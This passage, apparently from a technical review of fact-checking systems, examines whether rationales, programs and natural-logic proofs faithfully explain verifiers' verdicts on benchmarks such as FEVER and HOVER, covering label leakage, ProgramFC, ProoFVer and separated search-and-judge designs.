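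Complement control is one of the few remedies that should discourage one-sided selection. If a selector always leaves out the evidence against its verdict, the third network can learn to predict the opposite of whatever the leftover text suggests, so the selector has to include that evidence too. But the selector can still pass on all the evidence and add a code. Rationales also get longer, because when two sentences in a document each settle the claim, as in Crawford's, the selector must include both. On FEVER, the third network could often predict the verdict from the claim alone, so a builder should penalize the selector only for how much the leftover text improves that prediction.

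Liu and colleagues use a third network as an attacker, which selects text from the document to make the verdict model give the wrong label. If the verdict model has learned that a full stop means a positive review, the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review and get a positive prediction. The verdict model then learns to give each label equal probability on whatever the attacker selects. Training alternates between the attacker and the other two models.

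One danger is that the attacker will select genuine evidence, since a negative review may contain praise. Liu and colleagues prove that the verdict model can still learn from this praise if it is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. In the worst case, it is equally common in both. The verdict model then trains on the praise with a target of 1 ("positive") half the time, when the selector picks it, and a target of 0.5 the other half, when the attacker does, so its output settles at 0.75. For praise that appears only in positive reviews, the output stays near 1.

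The same arithmetic applies to a code. If the selector picks a full stop from every positive review and the attacker picks one from every negative review, the full stop also settles at 0.75. The method therefore makes a code less rewarding than evidence found on only one side, but does not rule it out. The method should suit FEVER, where documents contain evidence only for or only against a claim. When a document contains both, evidence may have no advantage over a code.

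On beer reviews, the attacker succeeded very often against an ordinary system, but only about half the time, close to chance, against one trained with the method. Agreement with human rationales rose by up to 9.0 F1 points, but each of those results came from a single random seed. *Breaking Free from MMI*, by several of the same researchers, repeats the comparison with five seeds and a budget of about 15%. The gains on four review datasets were then only 0.3 to 1.8 points, and on one of them the ordinary system's standard deviation was 10.4. The drop in attack success is better evidence than the F1 gains that the method reduces codes, but it also needs to be replicated.

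*Breaking Free from MMI* replaces the selector's verdict loss with a different goal. It trains the selector to maximise the length (norm) of the vector that the verdict model computes from the rationale, on the theory that a network produces longer vectors for input it has learned to use. This raised F1 by 1.8 to 6.2 points over the ordinary system. It also removes the direct reward for signalling the verdict, but the verdict model can still learn from any pattern in the selections, and such a pattern might then produce longer vectors too. The paper does not test for leakage. Adding the verdict loss back alongside the new goal raised F1 further, but it also restores the direct reward for signalling the verdict.

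### Limiting what the selector can read

A selector can't pass on information it never had. Oosterhuis and colleagues use this to build the only method here with a proof that it has no label or feature leakage. They call it sequential unmasking without reversion:

1. Start with an empty rationale.
2. Decide whether to stop, using only the text selected so far.
3. If not, choose what to select next, again using only the text selected so far.
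4. Add that text to the rationale permanently and return to step 2.

For the Crawford claim, the selector might start with the first sentence, find that it is about photographs, then select "Crawford married four times" and stop. The rationale contains both sentences because the selector read both. Rewriting the other sentences would not change the selection, because the selector never read them. This rules out one-sided selection as well as codes, since the selector cannot leave out opposing evidence that it has read. The proof covers how the system selects text for a new input, so a builder can train the two models by any method. Oosterhuis and colleagues used REINFORCE.

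The drawback is that the first choice can depend on the claim, which is always visible, but not on the document's text. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for a selector that picks exactly one feature when every combination of feature values is possible. Without leakage, the probability of selecting sentence 1 can depend only on sentence 1's text. Suppose rewriting sentence 1 made it more likely to be selected. The probabilities must add up to 1, so some other sentence would become less likely, and that sentence's probability would then depend on text outside it. Even an ordinary softmax over sentence scores leaks, because it divides by a total that includes the unselected sentences. Oosterhuis and colleagues conjecture that, when all combinations are possible, every leak-free selector is equivalent to some version of their procedure.

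The blind start would make rationales long in claim verification. If one of 12 sentences settles the claim and its position is unpredictable, the selector will read an average of 6.5 sentences to reach and include the right one. All of them belong in the rationale, which would make up more than half the document. Each step also needs another run of the selector, which adds computation. The claim can help the selector a little in choosing where to look, since a Wikipedia page usually gives a person's birth date in its first sentence. A builder could also let both models see the section headings and show those headings to the reader.

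In the ten-feature experiment, sequential selection was the only method that stayed within the leak-free limit. On six synthetic datasets with separate test data, it also matched or beat four leaking methods at ranking positive examples above negative ones. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that leakage gives a system more ways to overfit. They also tested the method on images of digits and clothing, where it beat REAL-X, but they did not test it on text.

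*Weaker selectors.* Holvoet suggests replacing the BERT selector with a smaller recurrent network, which might find informative words without being able to work out the verdict, but this is untested. A small selector may still be strong enough to leak the verdict if the task is easy for it, and the networks that learned one-pixel codes for digits were small too. A selector that can't judge the claim may also miss the evidence that settles it. Simple word matching is a possible compromise, because it can find sentences about Crawford's marriages without checking whether they support the claim. However, the number of matching words may itself correlate with the verdict.

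Jacovi and Goldberg describe a related ideal, a selector that truly summarises the text without access to the final task. They thought this would be hard to achieve and knew of no model that had achieved it.

Glockner and colleagues' design scores each sentence separately with the claim and takes the verdict from the highest-scoring one, which leaves little room for the choice of sentence to encode the verdict. For the sentence about photographs to signal "supported", some part of the system must have evidence that the claim is supported when it processes that sentence. A joint selector can have this evidence because it also receives "Crawford married four times". Glockner and colleagues' network receives only the claim and the sentence about photographs, and its verdict for that pair is fixed before any comparison with other sentences. The comparison only determines which pair's verdict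 is used. A feature such as a comma can still affect the result, but only if it is related to the verdict in the documents themselves.

The comparison depends on the unselected sentences, so this design fails Oosterhuis and colleagues' strict test. Training can turn that dependence into label leakage. In the example of Ann's parents, suppose the network gives any sentence about a teacher a confidence of 4 and any sentence about a doctor a confidence of 1. If the temperature is 1 and we ignore the input that contains only the claim, "Her mother was a doctor" gets a training weight of 0.50 when the father was also a doctor but only 0.05 when he was a teacher. About 91% of the training weight on that sentence therefore comes from cases labelled "supported", although the sentence alone leaves the claim at 50%. The network learns to predict "supported" by default when no sentence refutes the claim.

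Giving every sentence equal weight in training would remove this effect. The network would then be a verdict model trained on random single sentences, as in REAL-X, and its confidence would determine the rationale. But most of its training would be on irrelevant sentences, where it can only learn to guess the verdict from the claim's wording.

This kind of leakage should be rare on FEVER, where one sentence nearly always settles the claim. A version trained without rationale labels that could select up to two sentences reached 90.6% accuracy there, about the same as the single-sentence version. When a claim depends on several sentences together, the design either leaks this way or gets the verdict wrong.

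### Giving the verdict first

If a selector is likely to reach a verdict anyway, a builder can have the system predict the verdict first and disclose this order. Jacovi and Goldberg propose this design and call it predict-select-verify. A verdict model predicts a verdict from the whole document. A selector then looks for a short extract, and the program runs the same verdict model on that extract alone to check that it gives the same verdict. The reader gets the extract as evidence for the earlier verdict.

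The selection can't affect the verdict, so this avoids codes and dominant selectors, and the extract can't lower the verdict's accuracy. The verdict model must handle both full documents and extracts, so Jacovi and Goldberg also train theirs on randomly highlighted text, much as REAL-X does.

If the verdict model reads everything, the design loses the exclusion guarantee, because a sentence outside the extract may have decided the verdict. Someone disputing the decision can no longer say that the model never read that sentence. However, reading everything is an advantage for verdicts of "not enough information".

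The check is also weaker than it sounds, because many extracts may pass it, including trivial ones. On FEVER, a model can often reach its verdict from the claim alone, in which case almost any sentence would pass. A builder should also run the verdict model on the claim alone, and present an extract as evidence only if adding it clearly raises the model's confidence.

Jacovi and Goldberg make the extracts more informative by contrasting two verdicts. Suppose the verifier wrongly refutes the Crawford claim, and a user objects that "Crawford married four times" supports it. The program runs the verdict model on the claim and that sentence. If the model still outputs "refuted", it has misinterpreted the sentence. If it outputs "supported", the program searches for the smallest addition that changes the verdict back, perhaps the sentence that mentions three marriages, to show the user what outweighed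 the evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg search by brute force, which is practical for whole sentences because 12 sentences allow only 2,047 possible additions to the user's choice.

Jacovi and Goldberg demonstrate this on news articles. One model incorrectly labelled an article about a flaw in Siemens phones as science and technology, but would have chosen the correct label, business, without the headline. Adding back any one of the headline fragments "Siemens", "Cell" and "Users" restored the error. Jacovi and Goldberg selected these examples and did not test whether the contrasts help people.

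Predict-select-verify may be the better choice for a user who wants advice, because it keeps the accuracy of predicting from the full text and the user can still judge the extract. A bottleneck is more useful when someone needs assurance that certain text did not reach the verdict model, if the selector has passed the leakage tests.

### What has been tested on claims

Only two of these remedies have FEVER results in the studies above, and only the unfaithfulness loss has a measurement of leakage there.

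| Remedy | Data | Evidence on leakage |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | Synthetic data, digits, chest X-rays | Evaluator's accuracy, radiologists' rankings |
| Unfaithfulness loss | FEVER, MultiRC | Smaller gap to an independent model |
| G-RAT | Beer and hotel reviews | Recovery from a planted code |
| Liu and colleagues' attacker | Beer and hotel reviews, graphs | Attacks succeed about half the time |
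| Sequential selection | Synthetic data, digits, clothing | Proof, and a calculated limit on accuracy |
| Single-sentence scoring | FEVER, MultiRC, film reviews | None measured |
| Predict-select-verify | News articles | Worked examples |

The MultiRC results for the unfaithfulness loss are mixed. Among the most accurate runs, unfaithfulness fell from 0.11 to 0.04 at a 20% budget but rose from 0.00 to 0.02 at 40%.

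Results from reviews may not carry over to claim verification, where the claim's wording can give away the answer and the same sentence about four marriages can support one claim and refute another. For a verifier that usually needs only one sentence, single-sentence scoring is the easiest remedy to try first, and the evaluator trained on random sentences can test it. For longer rationales, REAL-X needs the fewest new components, because its verdict model is trained in the same way as that evaluator. It would also need a second evaluator, trained with a different random seed, so that the verifier isn't graded by its own verdict model.

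## Programs and proofs that compute the verdict

A rationale bottleneck controls what the verdict model reads, but a neural network still derives the verdict from the rationale. Other verifiers do that step in ordinary code. A language model writes a short program or proof for the claim, and a simple interpreter runs it and outputs the verdict. The reader can then check exactly how the verdict followed from the results of the individual steps. Neural networks usually still produce those results, so the explanation is only as trustworthy as the results themselves.

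### A program for a claim with two parts

*Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a system of this kind called ProgramFC. Codex, a language model trained on computer code, reads the claim and 20 example claims with their programs, then writes a program that can call three functions. Question returns a short answer to a question, Verify judges a simple statement true or false, and Predict combines earlier results with "and", "or" and "not" to give the verdict.

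For the claim that both James Cameron and the director of the film *Interstellar* were born in Canada, the program has four lines.

| Line | What the interpreter runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fact_1 = Verify("James Cameron was born in Canada.") | True |
| 2 | answer_1 = Question("Who is the director of the film Interstellar?") | Christopher Nolan |
| 3 | fact_2 = Verify("Christopher Nolan was born in Canada.") | False |
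| 4 | label = Predict(fact_1 and fact_2) | False |

Codex writes line 3 with a placeholder, and the interpreter fills in Nolan's name once it has the answer to line 2. Line 4 shows that the verdict would have been "true" if Verify had returned "true" on line 3.

This guarantee differs from the exclusion guarantee, which ProgramFC lacks. Question and Verify use the same language model, FLAN-T5, with different prompts, and each call receives all the evidence. Any sentence may therefore have influenced any answer, and the program doesn't show which ones did. A builder could add the exclusion guarantee by putting a selector in front of each call and printing the selected sentence next to that line of the program.

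The program also looks the same when there is no evidence. Pan and colleagues ran ProgramFC without documents, so FLAN-T5 had to answer from memory. The programs still ran, but the scores on their main dataset were only 53 to 54, little better than guessing. A reader can't tell from the four lines above whether FLAN-T5 found Nolan's birthplace in the evidence or recalled it from training.

Codex writes the program from the claim alone, which protects against a hidden verdict because it can't choose questions to suit evidence it hasn't seen. It may still remember facts about the subject, but this gives it much less opportunity to settle the verdict in advance than a selector that reads the whole document.

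Programs are useful only for claims that divide into parts. For the FEVER claim that Joan Crawford has had four marriages, the natural program is one call to Verify, followed by a line that repeats its answer. The interpreter would run this program exactly as written, but the reader would not learn how FLAN-T5 reached the answer.

### How much the program adds

Pan and colleagues tested ProgramFC on HOVER, a dataset of claims that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and on the FEVEROUS claims that need only sentences as evidence. HOVER groups its claims by the number of steps, or hops, needed to check them. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, when each system receives the gold evidence.

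| System | HOVER, 2 hops | HOVER, 3 hops | HOVER, 4 hops | FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5, asked directly | 73.69 | 65.66 | 58.08 | 90.81 |
| Codex, asked directly | 70.63 | 66.46 | 63.49 | 89.77 |
| DeBERTa | 77.22 | 65.98 | 60.49 | 91.98 |
| ProgramFC, one program | 74.10 | 66.13 | 65.69 | 91.77 |
| ProgramFC, vote of five programs | 75.65 | 68.48 | 66.75 | 92.69 |

The full system beats FLAN-T5 everywhere, by 2.0 points on two-hop claims and 8.7 on four-hop claims. On two-hop claims it loses to DeBERTa, an ordinary classifier that had trained on about 885,000 examples from FEVER and similar datasets. Two-hop claims are probably similar enough to those examples for the training to help.

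The single-program row better shows what programs contribute. One program improves on FLAN-T5 by less than half a point on two-hop and three-hop claims, so most of the gain there comes from voting. FLAN-T5 had only one attempt at each claim and might also have gained from voting. On four-hop claims, one program scores 7.6 points higher than FLAN-T5 but only 2.2 points higher than asking Codex directly, so some of the gain on long claims may come from adding a stronger model.

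Dividing the claim helps weak models most. On four-hop claims, ProgramFC with the 80-million-parameter FLAN-T5 scored about as well as the 11-billion-parameter version asked directly. Dividing the claim also helps find evidence, because a search for Nolan's birthplace is possible only after line 2 has produced his name. Searching at each step raised the share of gold paragraphs found for four-hop claims by 37.1%. However, ProgramFC takes four to five times as much computing time as FLAN-T5 alone. Current models are far stronger than Codex or FLAN-T5 and can probably check many four-hop claims in one pass, so the accuracy gain may have shrunk since 2023.

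### Where the programs go wrong

Pan and colleagues asked annotators to find the cause of 300 wrong verdicts, 100 for each number of hops. Every program followed the grammar and could run. In 71% of the two-hop cases, the program was sound and the error came from a wrong answer by Question or Verify. In 77% of the four-hop cases, the program was faulty, usually because its structure did not match the claim.

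One of the faulty programs checks a claim about Emery, a ghost town. Part of the claim is that Emery is near the city close to the Ohio Turnpike. The program should find that city and verify that Emery is near it. Instead, it looks up which city is near Emery and which is close to the turnpike, then verifies that the two cities are near each other. A reader can spot this mistake by comparing the program with the claim, without opening the evidence, a check that a classifier doesn't allow.

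The analysis covers only wrong verdicts, so it doesn't show how often a faulty program gives the right one. ProgramFC gets about a third of four-hop claims wrong, and 77% of those errors come from faulty programs, so faulty programs cause wrong verdicts on about a quarter of all four-hop claims. If a faulty program is right half the time by luck, another quarter of the claims have a correct verdict and a faulty explanation. This estimate is rough and the real share could be quite different, but it is a reason to check the programs behind correct verdicts too.

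This error analysis was also the only human evaluation. Pan and colleagues argue that programs help people understand and debug verdicts. The Emery example supports that for developers, but the paper reports no test with readers.

Both datasets also suit the method because the wording of the claims mostly shows how to divide them. In preliminary tests, Codex struggled with claims whose wording doesn't show this. For example, to check the claim that Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop, the program must ask when he lived and when the laptop was invented, though the claim mentions neither date.

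### Voting over five programs

In its best version, ProgramFC samples five programs for each claim, runs them all and outputs the majority verdict. A faithful explanation therefore has to include all five programs and the vote count, which is a lot to read. If four programs return "false" and one returns "true", the system could show the reader one of the four, but the verdict would have been the same without it. If the split is three to two, a wrong answer in one of the three could have decided the verdict, and a reader who sees only one program cannot know that.

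Voting over five programs adds only about 1.5 points on average with gold evidence. If the programs made independent mistakes and each was right 74% of the time, as on two-hop claims, the majority would be right about 89% of the time, but the actual score was 75.65. The programs share the same evidence and the same FLAN-T5 model, so they mostly make mistakes on the same claims. When ProgramFC had to find its own evidence for four-hop claims, voting lowered the score from 59.16 to 57.74.

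A builder who wants an explanation could let one of ProgramFC's five programs decide the verdict and use the other four only to flag disagreement. *A Graph-based Verification Framework for Fact-Checking* already uses the single-program version of ProgramFC, but only as a baseline.

 The 2025 paper chose it to make the comparison fair.

### Proofs in natural logic

*ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021) uses a proof instead of a program. Its verifier rewrites the claim piece by piece until it matches the evidence. Each line of the proof contains a span of the claim, the span of evidence that replaces it, and an operator for the relation between them. The operators come from natural logic, a system for reasoning on sentences without first translating them into formulas.

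In the table, *x* is the set of things the evidence span describes, *y* is the set the claim span describes, and *U* is the set of everything.

| Operator | Definition | Evidence span | Claim span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | x = y | "film" | "movie" |
| Forward entailment | x ⊂ y | "novel" | "book" |
| Reverse entailment | x ⊃ y | "book" | "novel" |
| Negation | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y = U | "not a novel" | "novel" |
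| Alternation | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y ≠ U | "novel" | "short story" |
| Cover | x ∩ y ≠ ∅ and x ∪ y = U | "not a novel" | "fiction" |
| Independence | any other case | "novel" | "bestseller" |

ProoFVer leaves out cover, which is very rare, and uses independence in its place.

A finite automaton, a machine that moves between a few fixed states, turns the sequence of operators into a verdict. It starts at "supported". Equivalence and forward entailment keep it there, negation and alternation move it to "refuted", and reverse entailment and independence move it to "not enough information", a state it can't leave. From "refuted", equivalence changes nothing, negation leads back to "supported", and a second alternation leads to "not enough information".

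Krishna and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that calls a novel a short story.

| Step | Change to the claim | Operator | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | None | Supported |
| 1 | Replace a phrase with an equivalent one | Equivalence | Supported |
| 2 | Replace "short story" with "novel" | Alternation | Refuted |
| 3 | Replace a name with another name for the same thing | Equivalence | Refuted |

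BART, the language model that writes the proofs, must copy claim spans from the claim and evidence spans from the evidence, so a proof can be wrong about what the evidence means but can't contain made-up evidence.

On FEVER's test set with all three verdicts, ProoFVer was 79.25% accurate, compared with 75.96% for the best classifier that used the same retrieved sentences. With a newer retriever, it reached 79.47%, just ahead of the 79.16% for that retriever's own classifier. It also depended much less on the claim's wording, scoring 81.70% on the symmetric test set, compared with 68.49% for the next best system. That lead nearly disappeared after all the systems had trained on some symmetric examples.

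These comparisons favour ProoFVer because it learned from more information. Krishna and colleagues created its training proofs with a paraphrase database, Wikidata and the logs of how FEVER's annotators had altered each claim. When they left out the logs, accuracy on the development set fell from 80.23% to 58.29%. They recovered most of the loss with a classifier that predicts the alterations, but the best version of this classifier was trained on 60,000 logged examples. Few builders will have similar logs for their own data.

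### Exact rules, wrong verdicts

The automaton always applies its rules correctly, but the rules don't cover everything language can express. One claim in FEVER is that the television series *Psych* is neither a drama nor a comedy, and the evidence calls it a comedy drama. ProoFVer writes one negation for "neither" and another for "nor". The first moves the automaton to "refuted", and the second moves it back to "supported".

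Another claim is that the song "Hot Right Now" is mistakenly attributed to DJ Fresh. ProoFVer writes the same operators as it would without the word "mistakenly" and supports the claim. For a claim that North Vietnam existed from 1934 to 1940, the evidence gives 1945 to 1976. ProoFVer compares the start and end years separately and finds an alternation each time, so its verdict is "not enough information" instead of the correct "refuted".

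A reader can see what went wrong in all three proofs. Krishna and colleagues tested how well people follow the proofs by asking 15 researchers and data scientists to predict ProoFVer's verdict. Participants predicted it correctly 81.67% of the time when they saw the proof and 69.44% when they saw the five retrieved sentences. For verdicts of "not enough information", the two accuracies were almost equal.

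This is weak evidence of faithfulness. The study replaced the operators with plain phrases such as "Evidence span contradicts the claim span", which nearly reveal the verdict. A reader who knew the automaton's rules would get the verdict right every time, regardless of why BART chose those operators.

### Operators that fit a verdict

BART processes the whole claim and all the retrieved evidence before it generates the first operator. It could therefore predict a verdict first and then generate operators that make the automaton output that verdict, much as a selector can choose text to fit a verdict. This would be easy, because one alternation is enough to refute a claim.

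ProoFVer's training does nothing to discourage this, because the proofs that BART learns to imitate were partly derived from the verdict. Krishna and colleagues had no human-written proofs, so they generated possible operator sequences for each training claim and discarded those that didn't end in the correct verdict. They then used the annotators' logs to choose among the rest. For example, if an annotator had paraphrased the original sentence, they assigned the altered span equivalence for a supported claim, alternation for a refuted one, and independence when there was not enough information.

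A builder can test for this by giving a separate model only the two spans from each line and asking how they are related. If the operator is right, the model should usually be able to recover it.

Strong, Aly and Vlachos (2024), in *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models*, nearly build this test into their system, Zero-NatVer. Llama 3 first divides the claim into chunks and matches each chunk to part of the evidence. For each natural logic operator, it then answers ten differently worded yes-or-no questions about the two spans, such as whether one is a paraphrase of the other. The model is given only these spans at this stage, so it has much less opportunity to choose an operator to fit an overall verdict.

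However, the spans are sometimes too short to judge. For the claim that *Oliver Twist* was published before *The Pickwick Papers*, the system matches "was published before" to the two publication dates, 1837 and 1836, but that phrase alone doesn't show which book should come first. Strong and colleagues therefore pass on a hint from the matching stage, where the model has all the text and writes a short explanation of each match. If the explanation contains a word such as "supports", the system allows only equivalence and forward entailment. If it contains one such as "refutes", the system allows only negation, reverse entailment and alternation.

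These hints determine much of the proof. If every chunk has a supporting hint, the automaton can't reach "refuted", regardless of the answers to the later questions. Removing the hints lowered accuracy by 6.78 points on average over four datasets, and by 14.8 points on a dataset of public health claims. The proof doesn't include the hints, so a reader sees the operator but not the earlier judgement that limited the choice. Printing each hint beside its operator would be a simple improvement.

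Zero-NatVer was also less accurate on average than the same Llama model asked directly for a verdict (59.9% compared with 62.7% across the four datasets), although it did better on two of them.

### Steps that don't match their names

A reader of a program assumes that each function does what its name says. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin et al., 2020) tested this assumption on programs whose functions, called modules, are small neural networks. The task was to decide whether a sentence correctly describes two photographs. For "All the dogs are black", the program finds the dogs, picks out the black ones, counts all the dogs and the black dogs, and checks that the counts are equal. Experts marked what each module should have output in 536 examples.

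Subramanian and colleagues first trained the modules only on the final answer. The system was 71.2% accurate, about the same as a network without modules (71.7%), but the modules' outputs had an average F1 of only 0.11 against the experts' marks, out of a possible 0.89. The counting module had access to features of the photographs, so it could do the finding and filtering itself, and the system didn't need meaningful outputs from the other modules.

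Three changes brought the modules closer to their names:

- They replaced the counting module with a simpler one that couldn't see the photographs.
- They trained the "find" and "filter" modules on separate examples with known answers.
- They hid the rest of the sentence from each module. In the phrase "red car", the vector for "car" can already contain the fact that the car is red, which leaves "filter" with nothing to do.

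Together these raised the modules' F1 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy to 68.7%. In a similar experiment with questions about text, training the modules on known intermediate answers made them more faithful without lowering accuracy.

ProgramFC avoids the main cause of this problem because its functions were not trained on the final verdict and they pass text to each other instead of vectors. Fine-tuning Question and Verify together on verdict labels could reintroduce the problem. The remedy is to collect correct answers for a few hundred intermediate steps and score each function separately.

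LOREN, a verifier from Chen, Bao and colleagues (2020), has a similar weakness. It gives a verdict on each phrase of a claim. For the claim that Donald Trump won the 2020 election, it should refute the word "won". Rules then combine the phrase verdicts. A claim is refuted if any phrase is refuted, supported if every phrase is supported, and otherwise lacks enough information. FEVER has no labels for phrases, so LOREN learns the phrase verdicts through a penalty that applies when their combined result disagrees with the verdict on the claim.

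A neural network, not the rules, computes LOREN's final verdict, using the full claim and evidence along with the phrase verdicts. The final verdict agreed with the rules for 96% of claims. Without the penalty, it agreed for only 54%, yet accuracy stayed at 81.1%, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed that the explanations had become meaningless. Outputting the rules' verdict instead would link the phrases exactly to the verdict, but lower accuracy by about 1.5 points, to 79.7%.

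A rationale can be uninformative even when it is exactly linked to the verdict. One version of LOREN gave every phrase in a claim the same verdict. This satisfied the rules almost perfectly, but only 34% of the phrases it identified as making a claim false actually did so.

### Leaving the last step to code

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's verdict depends on its checklist when the model writes the checklist and then states the verdict itself. Each of 12 models answered a set of yes-or-no questions about a claim and gave a verdict. The researchers then edited the answers to imply a different verdict and asked the model for its verdict again. One of their datasets was AVeriTeC, which contains real-world claims.

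Before the edits, the models' verdicts matched their own checklist answers about 70% of the time on average. The verdicts matched the answers both before and after the edits less than half the time. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, gave the verdict implied by the edited answers in only 12% of cases. Stronger instructions to trust the checklist did not reliably help.

Somov and colleagues then had eight of the models pass the checklist to an external tool that computed the verdict. On AVeriTeC, the gap between the two measures fell to three points or less for every model. This is partly by design, since the model now only has to copy the checklist. The result also doesn't show how the model filled in the checklist, and a model that has already chosen a verdict can write answers to match. But if a person corrects an answer, the tool computes the verdict from the corrected answer,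 as long as the model copies the checklist accurately. Having code read the checklist directly removes the risk of a copying error.

Running code during the check doesn't guarantee a faithful verdict if the model still chooses the label. In *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification*, a 2026 paper, a language model checks claims against tables by writing database queries or Python code, and an executor runs each piece. The model then gives the label as a separate action, so the reader can see which code ran but can't be sure that the label follows from its output.

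### Tables, solvers and translation errors

Tables suit executable verification because code can look up cells and do arithmetic exactly. *TabVer* (Aly and Vlachos, 2024) extends natural-logic proofs to tables. To check a claim that the total population of an area was larger than 12,000, the system generates a question about the total, takes four population figures from the table and adds them to get 12,238. It then compares this sum with "larger than 12,000" and assigns a natural-logic operator.

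TabVer was 71.4% accurate on FEVEROUS claims about tables after training on 64 examples. The same kind of language model used as a plain classifier scored 68.0%, and Binder, which translates claims into database queries, scored 62.7%. Always answering "refuted" would have scored 61.7%. Queries work poorly on Wikipedia's irregular tables. On a dataset with tidy tables, Binder came within half a point of TabVer.

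TabVer's language model writes the arithmetic itself, including the result. The system limits the model to numbers from the table and a fixed list of functions, but the model could still add the numbers incorrectly. Computing the sum in code would remove that source of error.

In *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, a 2026 paper, a language model writes a Python script to check a statement, and the script does the lookups and arithmetic. The researchers hide the cell values from the model so that it writes a general script that doesn't rely on particular numbers. Hiding the values also makes it harder for the model to write a script that produces a verdict chosen in advance.

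*VeriFin* (2026) uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all be true, to check numerical claims about companies. Language models propose which figures and calculation to use, and the system checks them against company filings before it looks at the claimed number. It then accepts or rejects the claim, or abstains if it can't establish the support it needs. *VeriFin* states that the solver's decision is conditional on the facts and calculation the system gave it.

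Conflicting evidence is harder to fit into a program. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) trains language models to write and score arguments about a claim, then computes one of three verdicts from the scored arguments. The method beat other systems that give faithful explanations and was competitive with those that don't. The calculation is exact, but the scores come from a trained model, so they need the same scrutiny as the modules in Subramanian and colleagues' experiment.

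Programs no longer have a clear advantage in accuracy, so the main reason to choose one is now that people can check its last step. *DARE* (2026) argues that program-writing verifiers for structured data invent relations that the data doesn't contain, follow a single line of reasoning without correcting it, and overestimate supporting evidence. DARE instead uses several language-model agents that look for evidence on both sides. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it was 88.12% accurate and matched or beat program-writing systems built on the much larger GPT-4o.

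That check is of little use if the program doesn't mean the same thing as the claim. Suppose the claim is that Joan Crawford had three marriages, and the evidence shows that she had four. The language model could translate the claim as "exactly three", which the code would refute, or as "at least three", which the code would support, and both programs would run without errors.

One common safeguard is to have a language model translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original claim. *FOL-Proof* (2026) points out that this translation can preserve a systematic error. Here, both formulas might come back as "Crawford had three marriages", and the comparison would miss the error. FOL-Proof instead uses fixed linguistic rules to derive the sentence's possible meanings, and a solver checks whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to one of them. A simpler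 precaution is to display the condition the code tested, such as "number of marriages is at least 3", next to the claim.

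## Separating evidence search from judgement in language-model systems

A rationale bottleneck can be built without training. One call to a language model, or an agent that runs many searches, can collect passages about the claim. A second call, known as the judge in most papers, starts a new conversation containing only the claim and those passages. For the Crawford claim, the judge would receive "Crawford married four times" but not the search queries, the rejected pages or the searcher's notes.

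The exclusion guarantee holds here because the judge's prompt is a new string, but ordinary code should assemble it. It is safest for the searcher to return only passage identifiers, and for a program to copy the passages from the source and sort them in a fixed order. Anything else included with the passages can convey an opinion. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), for example, the judge receives five retrieved sentences, each with its relevance score. Those scores come from a fixed retrieval system, so they probably do little harm, but scores assigned by an agent could reveal what the agent thinks of the claim.

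To stop the judge from treating missing evidence as refutation, the prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) allows "refuted" only when the evidence contains a statement that contradicts the claim.

### A judge with a fixed packet

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, built a verifier of this kind. Its judge is a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads the claim and a packet of at most eight passages. They compared several ways of filling the packet. The simplest is a single search with the claim as the query. They also tried asking a language model whether the packet is sufficient, planning up to three questions in advance, and letting an agent choose its own searches.

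For example, verifying the claim that the founder of Acme was born in France requires three passages, which state that Mira founded Acme, that she was born in Alder, and that Alder is in France. A searcher that has found the first two can then search for the country Alder is in. In all but one of the search methods, the judge doesn't receive the searcher's intermediate answers, so it has to connect the three passages itself.

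The judge returns a verdict and marks each passage as supporting or refuting the claim, with a confidence. A program then applies four rules and changes the verdict to "not enough information" if any of them fails:

- A verdict of supported or refuted needs at least one passage that the judge marked the same way with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- A verdict of supported needs the judge to report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
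- If the judge marked passages in both directions, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict needs passages on both sides.
- If the claim contains a word such as "said" or "announced", a second model call checks whether the cited passages establish who said what and when.

The rules use only the claim, the packet and the judge's reply, so they don't weaken the exclusion guarantee.

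### Tracing an error to search or judgement

A saved evidence packet shows whether the annotated evidence reached the judge. If it did and the verdict was still wrong, searching again would probably add work without correcting the verdict.

Pavlíček and colleagues traced the evidence for 293 claims from FEVER, FEVER 2.0 (a set of claims written to fool verifiers) and AVeriTeC. They first searched small collections containing only annotated evidence, then the full collections of 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and a large archive of web pages. The table shows results from a single search for the claims with annotated evidence.

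| Where the error arose | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence missing from the collection | 0 | 37 |
| Search did not find the evidence | 0 | 28 |
| Search found it, but it was left out of the packet | 2 | 3 |
| System failure | 4 | 2 |
| All the evidence in the packet, wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

Almost every error with the small collections was one of judgement, while most errors with the full collections occurred on claims with incomplete evidence, although the missing evidence didn't necessarily cause them. For AVeriTeC, the full-collection figures only show whether the packet had a passage from every web page the annotators cited, and another page may contain the same fact. The verifier was right on 38% of the AVeriTeC claims with a cited page missing from the collection and 33% of those with every cited page present.

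Accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. On the two Wikipedia datasets, nearly all the loss was on claims labelled "not enough information". Of FEVER's 34 such claims, the verifier got 24 right with the small collection and 6 with the full one. For many of them, the small collection had nothing on the subject, which made abstaining easy. The full Wikipedia has related pages, and the judge usually gave a definite verdict from them. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether those verdicts were justified, so some of the "not enough information" labels could be wrong.

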